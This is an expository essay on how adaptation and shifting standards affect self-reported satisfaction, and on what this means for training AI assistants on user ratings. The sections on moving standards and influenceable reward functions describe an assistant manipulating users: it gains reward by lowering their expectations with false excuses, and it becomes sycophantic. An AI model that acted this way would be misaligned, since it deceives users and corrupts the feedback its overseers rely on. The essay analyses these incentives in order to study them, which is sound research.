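The satisfaction treadmill predicts that winners will feel better while their satisfaction returns to its old level. The Swedish results suggest the opposite, since the winners were more satisfied with their lives but not measurably happier from day to day. The mental-health questionnaire comes closest to measuring affect, because people report how often they have had particular good and bad feelings in the last two weeks. The happiness question mixes affect with an overall judgment, since people report how happy they are "all things considered".

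Kahneman had already found the same pattern in his own research. With an interdisciplinary team, he asked large samples of women to reconstruct a day in detail and report how they had felt during each part of it. In the first batch of data, teachers in top-rated schools and teachers in inferior ones differed more in how satisfied they were with their work than in how they felt while doing it. Kahneman had expected living conditions to affect feelings more than satisfaction, and the team was so confident of this that it misread the results as a confirmation. Income, marriage and education were also related more to satisfaction than to feelings.

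Kahneman attributes feelings mainly to personality and to how people spend their time. High-income women had more enjoyable activities than poor women, but also spent more time on work they did not enjoy. He gave up the idea of an aspiration treadmill, though he still found it attractive.

His results count against the idea that rising standards explain why circumstances seem to affect satisfaction so little, but they don't show that standards stay fixed. If a woman's life improves, her standard might rise by only part of the improvement, leaving her more satisfied than before but less satisfied than if her standard had stayed the same. Researchers have to measure the standard itself to find out whether this happens.

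### The income people call sufficient

Economists do this for money simply by asking people how much they need. Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, used more than 6,000 interviews with residents of Switzerland from the early 1990s. Interviewers asked respondents how satisfied they were with their lives, from 1 to 10, and what monthly household income they would consider "sufficient" in their circumstances. The average household received about 5,650 Swiss francs a month, and the average amount considered sufficient was about 4,420. Most respondents therefore understood "sufficient" as something closer to their standard for income than to a distant ambition.

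On average, households with 10% more income gave a figure 4.2% higher for the income they would consider sufficient. Among people with the same income, those with higher income aspirations tended to be less satisfied with their lives.

Stutzer's estimates, taken together, imply that when a household's income doubles, the income it considers sufficient rises by about 34%. Life satisfaction would rise by about 0.30 points if that standard stayed the same, but the higher standard takes away about 0.11 points, leaving a gain of about 0.18. The rising standard therefore cancels a little over a third of the benefit. Older Dutch research that Stutzer cites put the loss higher, at about 60%.

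Neighbours' incomes also affect the standard. In communities where the average income was 10% higher, the income people considered sufficient was 1.9% higher. Part of this could reflect higher rents, so Stutzer compared people who had contact with their neighbours to people who did not, since both groups pay local prices. The effect was 2.3% for those with contact and 1.2% for the rest, which suggests that comparison with neighbours accounts for at least some of it.

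Standards seem to rise more easily than they fall. People whose finances had improved adjusted their aspirations more fully than people whose finances had worsened. If the same holds for other things, someone who loses a good service will keep judging its replacement by the old standard for some time.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the interviews took place only once, so the calculation compares different households rather than following households whose income doubled. People who understate their income may also understate what they need, which would make the two figures move together even if income had no effect on needs. Stutzer checked this against a separate Swiss survey that questioned people in 1999 and again in 2000. Households with 10% more income in the first year named a minimum income 4.5% higher in the second, which is close to the original result. An error in a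 single interview is therefore a less likely explanation, but people who habitually understate both figures would do so in both years.

The link between aspirations and dissatisfaction is also uncertain. Unhappy people may report higher aspirations because they hope that money would help, and a neurotic person may be both dissatisfied and demanding. Leaving out the 137 least satisfied respondents weakened the link but did not remove it. When Stutzer used average community income to isolate the part of people's aspirations that came from outside, the estimates became too imprecise to settle the matter.

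Stutzer could not rule out that income matters only through the gap between what people have and what they consider sufficient. Even then, growth would not be pointless, because aspirations rose more slowly than income and the gap was more favourable for the rich. This explanation is also compatible with a finding that surprised Kahneman. In a poll of more than 130,000 people in 126 countries, life satisfaction correlated at over 0.40 with national income per head, which would be hard to explain if people adapted fully to their country's prosperity.

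### When the numbers change their meaning

Stutzer's respondents stated their standard in francs, a unit that means the same to everyone. Life satisfaction has no such unit, and a person may change what they mean by a 7 without noticing.

Health researchers have studied this problem as "response shift". Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, define it as a change in the meaning of a person's evaluation of herself. They give three sources. After months of chemotherapy, a patient may reserve the words "severe fatigue" for something much worse than she used to (recalibration). She may care more about her family and less about her career (reprioritisation). Or she may start to count peace of mind as part of quality of life (reconceptualisation). Recalibration covers any change in her internal standards, including changes in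 what she finds acceptable and in what she means by a number.

Anchoring vignettes are one way to detect such changes. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) set out the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate themselves and then rate short descriptions of imaginary people on the same scale. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how people rate them should reflect differences in how they use the scale. The researchers asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. Chinese respondents claimed more influence than Mexican ones, even though Mexico held competitive elections. The vignette correction reversed the order.

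The same method can compare one person's ratings at two times. Suppose Lena rates how well she gets about, from 0 to 10, before a knee injury and again two years after it. Each time she also rates Paul, who has to rest on the way to the corner shop, and Rosa, who can walk for an hour but can't run.

| | Lena | Paul | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Two years after | 7 | 5 | 9 |

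Lena still rates her own mobility 7, but she now rates Paul 5 instead of 3 and Rosa 9 instead of 8. Before the injury, she placed herself (7 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 0.8 of the way from Paul to Rosa. Now she places herself (7 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0.5 of the way, which is 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 on her original scale. Her mobility, as she sees it, has fallen by 1.5 points. She appears to have adapted completely because a change in how she uses the scale has hidden the fall.

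This correction needs three assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that Lena uses the scale in the same way for herself as for Paul and Rosa. It fails if she rates strangers more kindly than herself. The second, vignette equivalence, is that she pictures Paul's and Rosa's mobility in the same way both times. It could easily fail here, because an injured knee may teach her what having to rest on the way to a shop is like. The third is that the steps between numbers on the scale are equal. King and colleagues offer a simpler version that avoids this last assumption by using only the order of the ratings, but it would miss Lena's decline, since she rates herself between Paul and Rosa both times. More vignettes would make this version more sensitive.

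Even if all three assumptions hold, vignettes can't separate a changed scale from a changed standard. If Lena had come to think that a short walk is all anyone needs, she would also rate Paul more generously. It could help to ask her both times how far a person should be able to walk to get about acceptably. If she says two kilometres each time but rates Paul and Rosa higher than before, her use of the scale has probably changed.

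Other researchers replace the imaginary people with questions that have the same objective answer for everyone. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, put such calibration questions to about 3,350 online workers. Respondents used the scale in substantially different ways, and the differences were related to their demographic characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed some standard findings about well-being but not others. The study compares different people, so it doesn't establish how much one person's use of a scale changes over the years.

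*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* examines drift within a person and argues that panel studies may overstate how strongly and quickly people adapt. It compares ratings on a scale with plots of the same people's life satisfaction over ten years. If adaptation were common, many plots should rise or fall and then return to their starting level. Of the 1,127 people whose plots moved by more than a point in total, only 147 (13%) ended close to where they began on both the plot and the scale. Among those with larger movements, 75 of 640 (12%) did. These counts suggest that adaptation is uncommon, but the effect of a recent setback may not have had time to fade, and a plot that returns to its starting level may reflect a problem that went away rather than adaptation to it.

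Scale recalibration could affect the Swedish lottery results too. Because chance decided who won, winners and losers should have used the scale the same way before the draw. But winning may change what a person means by a 9, for instance if she meets richer people. In that case the true effect on life satisfaction is larger than Lindqvist and colleagues found.

### Moods and trade-offs among patients

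Illness is a hard test of adaptation because healthy people expect it to make them miserable. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) compared 49 patients with kidney failure, who relied on regular dialysis to clean their blood, with 49 matched healthy people. For a week, both groups carried handheld computers that prompted them at intervals to report their mood. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy. When healthy participants imagined life on dialysis, they predicted much worse moods than the patients reported.

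These reports describe the present moment, so they depend less on memory or on a judgment of life as a whole. They are therefore better evidence of hedonic adaptation than answers to a question about satisfaction. But they still use a scale, and a patient might call an afternoon pleasant that a healthy person would find only tolerable. With 49 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small difference. The researchers had no record of the patients' moods before they fell ill.

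Researchers can't tell from mood reports whether patients would still rather be well, so they use trade-off questions. In a time trade-off, a patient might choose between ten years with her condition and a shorter life in full health. If she finds ten years with the condition just as good as eight and a half in full health, she would give up 15% of the ten years to be rid of it.

*Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) reports that people who currently had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, were willing to give up about 15% of their remaining lives to be without it. If dialysis patients feel the same way about kidney failure, a person can be in a normal mood most of the time and still want very much to be cured.

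Trade-offs avoid the problem of scale recalibration, because a year of life stays the same length when a patient gets used to her illness, but they have other problems. The question draws attention to the colostomy, which the patient may not think about for most of the day. Her answer can also change with experience. Smith and colleagues found that former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, placed a lower value on life with a colostomy than current patients did. Like Sen's farm labourer, the former patients had tried both lives, which might make them better judges. But they may mostly remember the difficult first months, while current patients may have become used to the bag or lowered their expectations.

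A trade-off question would help with Omar as well. We could ask how much cheaper the flat above the bar would have to be for him to move back. If he wants as large a discount as he did a month after the move, quiet still matters to him, even though his rating has fallen. But his answer would not explain why the rating fell. He might want the same discount even if he no longer enjoys the quiet, because he expects the noise to bother him again. Each possible process needs its own test, and the table lists the tests for a lasting improvement like his.

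| Process | Affect | Absolute rating | Willingness to trade | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic adaptation | Rises, then returns towards its old level | Returns if he rates by how he feels, but may stay high if he judges the flat on its merits | Can stay high, because going back would be unpleasant | Mood reports, repeated from before the change until long after it |
| Aspiration adaptation | Can stay raised, though disappointed expectations may lower it | Returns as the standard catches up | Stays high | Asking at intervals what he would find acceptable, in units such as francs or decibels |
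| Scale recalibration | Stays raised, though reported mood may drift if he also uses the mood scale differently | Returns as the numbers change their meaning | Stays high | Anchoring vignettes or calibration questions, together with a check that his standard has not moved |

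## What a learning system does when the rater's standard moves

If a user's standard rises towards what she receives, a good assistant will slowly stop getting good ratings. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this affects a system that learns from those ratings. The model covers only aspiration adaptation, so the user's feelings and her use of the scale stay fixed.

### Ratings that fade

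In each round the user receives an output of quality q_t, compares it with her standard s_t and gives an absolute rating r_t. Her standard then moves part of the way towards what she received:

r_t = q_t − s_t

s_{t+1} = s_t + λr_t

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the rater's standard moves. At 0 the standard never moves, and at 1 it jumps to the quality of the last output. Suppose the standard starts at 5 and λ is 0.5. System A always produces outputs of quality 6, and system B outputs of quality 8.

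| Round | Standard of A's user | Rating of A | Standard of B's user | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 0.25 | 7.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5.88 | 0.13 | 7.63 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 5.94 | 0.06 | 7.81 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 5.97 | 0.03 | 7.91 | 0.09 |

By the sixth round, a developer would struggle to tell the two systems apart, although B is still two points better. Thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback would be even less informative, because both systems beat the user's standard in every round and so each would get six thumbs-up.

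The rating also depends on who gives it. A new user rates A at +1, while someone used to B has a standard of 8 and rates A at −2. If the developer moved A's long-standing users to B, their ratings would jump to 2 and then fall to 1, 0.5 and so on, and the developer could easily conclude that B had got worse since its launch.

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), a paper on recommender systems, represents hedonic adaptation as a steady drift back to a fixed baseline. The system can't exploit this drift, because its recommendations don't affect it. In the moving-standard model, by contrast, the user's standard responds to what she receives, so the system has some control over that standard.

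### What the ratings add up to

Many learning systems aim for a high total over time instead of a high rating in each round. The total is easy to work out here. The second equation says that λr_t = s_{t+1} − s_t, so each rating is proportional to the change in the standard that follows it. Adding up T rounds, all the intermediate standards cancel:

r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1} = (s_T − s_0)/λ

Over a long run, A's user ends up with a standard of 6, so her ratings total (6 − 5)/0.5 = 2. B's ratings total (8 − 5)/0.5 = 6. A developer who follows new users from their first day and adds up their ratings will therefore still rank B first. Average ratings barely separate A from B over a long run, because both averages fall towards zero.

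Under this formula, the total rating depends only on the user's starting and final standards. Suppose a system provides quality 8 for a year and then quality 6 for a year. The user awards about 6 points while her standard climbs to 8 and takes back about 4 while it sinks to 6. The total is about 2, the same as if she had received quality 6 all along, so the higher quality in the first year doesn't increase the total.

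Suppose the system can also lower the user's standard by talking to her. It might tell her that no assistant can find reliable sources, or that a vague answer is the best anyone could give. If A does this once and her standard drops from 6 to 5, her next ratings are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. In general, lowering the standard by d adds d/λ to the long-run total. The gain is larger when standards adapt slowly, because the user takes longer to return to her old expectations. With λ = 0.1, a one-point drop adds 10.

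Raising A's quality permanently from 6 to 7 would add the same amount. A system that learns from the total therefore gains as much from one discouraging remark as from a lasting improvement, and the remark is probably easier to produce. A can also repeat it. If A lowers the user's standard by half a point after every round, its rating stays at 1 for as long as she uses it. After six rounds, A has overtaken B, the better system, by 6 points to 5.91.

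Poor service would also lower her standard, but in this model the system gains nothing overall from it. Dropping from quality 6 to 5 loses 2 points while the standard falls, and returning to 6 only regains them. If standards fall more slowly than they rise, as Stutzer's figures on income suggest, the system ends up with fewer points. With λ = 0.25 on the way down and 0.5 on the way up, it would lose 4 points and regain 2.

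Lowering someone's expectations isn't always wrong. A user who expects an assistant to predict share prices ought to expect less, and an honest assistant would say so. But the total rewards an honest warning and a false excuse equally. The model doesn't show how far an assistant's words can move a user's standard in practice.

### Reward functions that a system can influence

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of incentive in a more general setting. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. It consists of the situations a system can be in, the actions it can take, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or way of acting, that has the highest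 expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change with the person's state of mind. Each possible state of mind, written θ, has its own reward function R_θ. They also let an action affect the person's next state of mind as well as the outside world. The moving-standard model is a simple example, where θ is the user's standard s and her reward function is q − s.

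When the reward function can change, someone has to decide which version of the person judges each step. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. If Bob judges each step by his preferences at the time, the running total goes −100, 0, 100, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step on. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning do something close to this, because each click reflects what the user wants when clicking.

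Bob's two reward functions favour different policies. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The moving-standard model isn't ambiguous in this sense, because a user rates higher quality more highly whether her standard is 5 or 8. Persuading her to lower her standard improves nothing, but a learner that maximises her ratings as they come in will do so anyway. A system can therefore be rewarded for influencing a user even when there is no disagreement about what is good, a possibility Carroll and colleagues mention in a footnote.

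It compares eight objectives that a developer might choose. The last column of the table applies each of them to the moving-standard model.

| Objective | Which reward function judges a step | Gain from lowering the standard by one point |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Up to 1/λ |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | One point for every step, if the standard stays low until the end |
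| Initial reward | The person's at the start | None |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had at that step without the system | None |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not change how it develops | Forbidden |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with later steps ignored | None, unless a reply lowers the standard that she applies to that same reply |
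| Privileged reward | One that the developer picks as correct | None |
| ParetoUD | All that she could come to have | None |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which accepts only policies that score at least as high as doing nothing under every possible reward function. From these, it picks one that cannot be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. This works well in the moving-standard model because users agree that 8 is better than 6, whatever their standard.

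The gain from changing a rater's standard is largest under final reward, which scores behavior by the standard the rater ends up with. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this, since raters judge a reply after reading it. Anything in the reply that changes the rater's mind can then raise its score. Carroll and colleagues see this as one way to understand sycophancy.

Most of the other objectives remove the incentive to lower the user's standard, and the simplest remedy seems to be initial reward, which scores outputs by the standard she started with. This is safe when only her standard moves, since a fixed standard ranks outputs in the same order as a moving one, but it is much less safe when her wants change. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot is trained on the preferences of Charlie, who at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot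 would go on encouraging them even if he was about to question them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he will dislike the life once he has it. A system rewarded according to his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

The constrained version has the opposite fault. Good service raises a user's standard, so a system that is not allowed to change how her standard develops is also not allowed to serve her well. In Bob's case, even ParetoUD permits only inaction, because at least one of the two Bobs objects to each alternative.

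Shortening the system's horizon only partly solves the problem. Carroll and colleagues agree that it removes some incentives, such as the incentive to lower standards for the sake of later ratings, but they note that it can create others. Clickbait earns a click now but reduces trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A short horizon also doesn't stop a system from opening a reply with the claim that the question is nearly impossible, which lowers the user's standard just before the user applies it.

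They also prove that, in a simple class of cases where influence changes the person permanently, real-time reward always favours influence that raises the average reward per step, provided the horizon is long enough. A single discouraging remark to A's user would not raise the long-run average, because her standard recovers, but repeating the remark every round would.

The paper's examples are small, and it assumes that the person's possible reward functions are already known. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems fail in these ways. The mathematics alone may not determine the correct choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's numbers could also describe a case where the influence seems desirable. Someone might, for instance, hate his first piano lessons and later be glad of them.

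Later studies of real use, such as the one by Sharma and colleagues, supply part of the missing evidence by showing that users reward some potentially distorting replies, but they don't show that training taught the assistant to change what users want.

### What a comparison cancels

Asking for comparisons instead of scores removes much of the problem. Suppose a user sees replies from A and B to the same question. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between their scores is (8 − s) − (6 − s) = 2, so her standard, s, cancels. She picks B with probability σ(2), or 0.88, whether she is a new user with a standard of 5 or a regular user of B with a standard of 8. There is also no benefit in persuading her to lower her standard, because that raises both scores equally.

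Comparing replies works only if the rater applies the same standard to both. Developers who build comparisons from separate scores can't rely on that. If a new user gives reply A, of quality 6, a score of 1, and a regular user in her sixth round gives reply B, of quality 8, a score of 0.09, pairing the two scores makes A the winner. The reward model then learns to rank the worse reply higher.

Even in a true comparison, the standard cancels only because the model subtracts it from quality and counts points above and below it equally. Many people mind falling short of what they expect more than they enjoy exceeding it, which economists call loss aversion. Suppose each point below the standard counts double. The new user still scores B two points higher than A. The regular user of B scores B at 0 and A at −4, so she picks B with probability σ(4), or 0.98. A reward model trained on her choices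 would estimate B's lead as twice as large as one trained on the new user's choices would. The size of the lead matters when the developer has to weigh it against something else, such as cost.

When replies are rated on more than one attribute, a shift in users' standards can change which reply they prefer. Suppose one reply scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, while another scores 5 for accuracy and 7 for warmth. If users add up the points above and below their standards, the accurate reply wins by one point, whatever their standards for each attribute. If shortfalls count double, the winner depends on those standards, and so on the users' histories.

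| What the user is used to | Score of the accurate reply | Score of the warm reply | Chance that she picks the accurate reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 8, warmth 5 | 0 | −6 + 2 = −4 | 98% |
| Accuracy 5, warmth 7 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | 27% |

The two users care equally about accuracy and warmth, and choose differently only because each especially dislikes losing what she has been getting. A developer whose current assistant is warm but careless would collect comparisons mostly from people like the second user and train the next version to be warm and careless too.

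Comparisons also can't recover a preference that the rater no longer has. Suppose Nadia, the user who stopped wanting reliable sources, would once have rated an answer two points higher for having them, and so would have picked it over the same answer without sources 88% of the time. If she now gives sources no weight, the two answers score the same and she picks each half the time. Subtracting one score from the other cancels a shift in her standard, but it can't undo this change in her reward function.

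### Learners with moving standards of their own

Economists studied learning with moving standards in the 1990s, but they gave the standard to the learner instead of the rater. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) models two players who repeat a game many times. Each player repeats her last action if the result met her aspiration level, and sometimes switches if it didn't. Her aspiration then moves a little towards that result, and occasionally shifts at random.

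One of their games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. They found that when aspirations move slowly and disturbances are rare, the players cooperate most of the time in the long run. Slow-moving aspirations help because players who slip from cooperating into cheating each other still expect the better result, so they stay dissatisfied and keep switching until they are cooperating again.

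*Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) models a single decision-maker who becomes more likely to repeat an action when its result beats her aspiration and less likely when it falls short. For example, a commuter might value the bus at 6 and the train at 8. If her aspiration stays at 5, both satisfy her, and a few early bus rides may lead her to take the bus for good. If her aspiration follows her results, the bus soon stops seeming like a success, while the train still beats what she expects. A moving standard can therefore help a learner find the better option.

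A moving standard can also mislead a learner when results are uncertain. Börgers and Sarin showed that such a learner may end up matching probabilities. If an option succeeds 70% of the time, she chooses it about 70% of the time, though she would do better to choose it always. Each time the better option fails, she is disappointed and goes back to the worse one.

These learners have no incentive to manipulate anyone, because the only standard involved is their own. Their behaviour suggests that a moving standard is not in itself a defect. A rating that compares an output with what came before may be a good guide to what to do next, provided the learner treats it as a comparison.

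### Feedback on the learner's current behaviour

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give feedback of this relative kind. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and it behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same first step, which began a route that avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The workers responded to each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

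| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. This roughly matches the moving-standard model, in which A earns +1 from a new user and −2 from a user accustomed to B. If participants had judged only the change, however, the formerly good dog should have received the harshest feedback and the alright dog about zero. Instead, the alright dog had the lowest average, although the difference between the two groups was not significant. Perhaps participants also expected the dog to improve and punished it when it didn't.

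MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). Here s is the situation, not the standard. Q^π(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a and then follows its present policy π, and V^π(s) is the total it can expect if it follows π from the start. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour, and that behaviour serves as the standard.

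The algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats the trainer's feedback as the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the learner's current average. The learner picks an action according to its current probabilities, and the trainer gives feedback. The algorithm then adjusts the learner's settings to make the action more likely if the feedback was positive and less likely if it was negative, by an amount that depends on the size of the feedback. Suppose an assistant gives a reply of quality 6 three times out of four and a reply of quality 8 otherwise. Its average quality is 6.5, so a trainer who follows the advantage function gives the weaker reply −0.5 and the better one +1.5. The better reply becomes steadily more common. Once the assistant always gives it, the feedback is zero and the assistant stops changing.

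In COACH, fading ratings do no harm because zero feedback means that no change is needed, not that the reply is worthless. The trainer's standard doesn't matter on average either, as long as it is the same for every action available at that moment. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so the effects of subtracting the same amount from the feedback on each action cancel out on average.

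TAMER, an older method, treats each piece of feedback as a sample of how good an action is, so it can go wrong when feedback fades. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small robot. They used many rapid rewards to train it to stay still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was lower than TAMER's estimate for staying still, so it pulled that estimate below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward makes an action more likely.

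With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER failed on the two that combined simpler behaviours. These tests were informal, and the trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew which kind of feedback the algorithm needed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted the method to neural networks, with feedback of −1, 0 or 1. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a variant converges if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage. The dog experiment shows that people's feedback only approximates the advantage. By then, language model developers had mostly turned to pairwise comparisons, but it was still an open question what raters compare an action with.

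### Comparing with the best available choice

Reward models for robots and games often learn from comparisons of segments, which are short stretches of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this ignores what people know about the situation before and after the segment. They propose that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one that wastes less of what was possible:

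regret(segment) = the sum over its steps of V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Here V*(s) is the most reward obtainable from situation s, and Q*(s, a) is the most obtainable after taking action a there. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is the best available. The probability that a rater prefers segment 1 is σ(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1).

Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. In one segment it moves two steps towards the goal, and in the other it moves two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will split evenly. Moving away wastes two steps and requires two more to retrace them, so that segment's regret is 4. The regret model predicts that σ(4), or 98%, of raters will prefer the segment that moves towards the goal. The two models also treat luck differently. Someone who buys a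 lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but the purchase was still a poor decision and counts as regret.

Knox and colleagues had online workers compare segments in a delivery game and found that the regret model predicted the workers' choices better. It also led to reward functions that produced better driving.

A further advantage of comparisons based on regret is that they reflect any constant added to the reward for every step, because that constant can change which action is best. If each step earns one point instead of losing one, for example, the agent should wander forever and avoid the goal. Comparisons by partial return miss this change, since both segments gain equally. The same problem would arise if a developer added up an assistant's scores over a whole conversation. Long conversations would score higher if all the scores were positive, and short ones would if all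 were negative, although nothing in the comparisons favoured either.

Under the regret model, a user compares each output with the best one available, so her standard doesn't fall as she receives mediocre outputs. If quality 8 is available, she judges an output of quality 6 to be two points short, however many she has received. But the model assumes that she can recognise the best choice, which Knox and colleagues admit is less likely when the rater lacks expertise. It is also less likely when she has adapted. A user who has never seen an assistant cite a reliable source may think that an answer without one can't be improved.

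A second paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens if people choose by regret but the developer assumes they choose by partial return. The reward model then learns how far each action falls short of the best one, and the developer treats this shortfall as the reward. In theory the mistake does little harm. The best action in every situation scores zero and all others score less, so a system that maximises these scores still picks the best actions.

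Reward models contain errors, which may give a small positive total to a sequence of actions that returns to its starting point. A system that adds up rewards could then repeat this loop forever instead of finishing its task. If every loop has a negative total, the system will hurry to finish even when it shouldn't. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations to compare adding up the scores with taking the highest-scoring action each time. Performance differed in 75 simulations, and the loop totals correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those 75.

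This gives a different reading of how developers train conversational assistants. Systems such as ChatGPT learned to maximise the score of each reply without regard to the rest of the conversation. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward. If the score instead measures how far a reply falls short of the best one, with later consequences already counted, then choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is correct. The code is the same on both readings, but the second requires the developer to trust the rater more, because the rater must have judged correctly where each reply would lead.

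### Leading raters towards a chosen standard

Researchers have since tried to change how people make comparisons instead of finding a formula that fits those comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the rules of a delivery game, with points for coins and for reaching the goal, and then asked them to compare pairs of routes. They wanted to change how people compared routes without changing what people considered a good result.

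In the first experiment, which had about 40 people in each group, the screen displayed the partial return or the regret of each route. People's choices moved towards the routes favoured by whichever number they saw, even though nobody had told them to use it, and the reward functions learned from those choices mostly improved. A developer can't normally display these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function that the ratings are supposed to reveal.

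The researchers trained some groups of ten people to compare routes by partial return and others by regret. Both kinds of training changed people's choices in the game they trained on. Regret training also improved the learned reward functions, but partial return training made them worse, which the researchers attribute to the missing constant. When people moved on to a different game, with a spaceship, partial return training still affected their choices and regret training did not. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people's choices were also already closer to the regret model than trained people's choices were to the partial return model, which left less room for regret training to change them.

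The easiest method was to reword the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on choices, though the reward functions learned from the answers to both questions improved. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that they would consider where each path would probably lead. This wording moved their choices significantly towards regret, which was not the intended model.

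Each group had nine or ten people, so one or two unusual participants could account for some of these results, especially as the statistical tests treated every comparison as a separate observation. The participants had also learned exactly how many points everything was worth, which raters can't do for a quality like tact because it has no correct point value.

Experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that part of a rater's standard depends on what the developer asks. A developer could ask users to compare a reply with the best one they can imagine, or with a fixed example that stays on the screen. The experiments did not test whether such instructions keep a standard stable over months of use. The fixed example looks more promising, because what a user can imagine may narrow to match the replies she has been receiving.

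## Stated satisfaction as the training signal

A thumbs-up is the easiest candidate signal to collect, but its value for training depends partly on whether users would still agree with it later.

A user may later rate the same reply differently for two reasons. The user in the angry-message case changed her mind because she learned what happened next, and her standard may not have changed. A user whose standard has adapted would change her rating without learning anything new about the reply. A developer can deal with the first problem by asking for ratings later, but that may make the second worse because the standard has had longer to change. Most recent studies of AI feedback concern the first problem.

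### The case for asking users

User ratings are plentiful and cost almost nothing. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement OpenAI published in spring 2025, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a thousand of them rated a single reply, OpenAI would receive 500,000 ratings a week.

The ratings also come from the person the assistant should be serving. She knows whether she has already tried a suggested repair, or whether a condolence letter sounds like her. A developer who overrules her has to decide what she ought to want instead, and can be accused of paternalism.

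Negative ratings are especially useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Perhaps a link was dead or the code didn't run. Low standards do little to weaken this signal, because someone who expects little and still presses thumbs-down has probably met a real fault. However, the ratings miss the faults that such users no longer bother to report.

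### Raters who came back after two years

There is also good experimental evidence, from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), that training on ratings produces replies people like. The study used an earlier dataset, PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from 21 language models in 2023, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers used these ratings to tune two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a short numerical profile of each rater.

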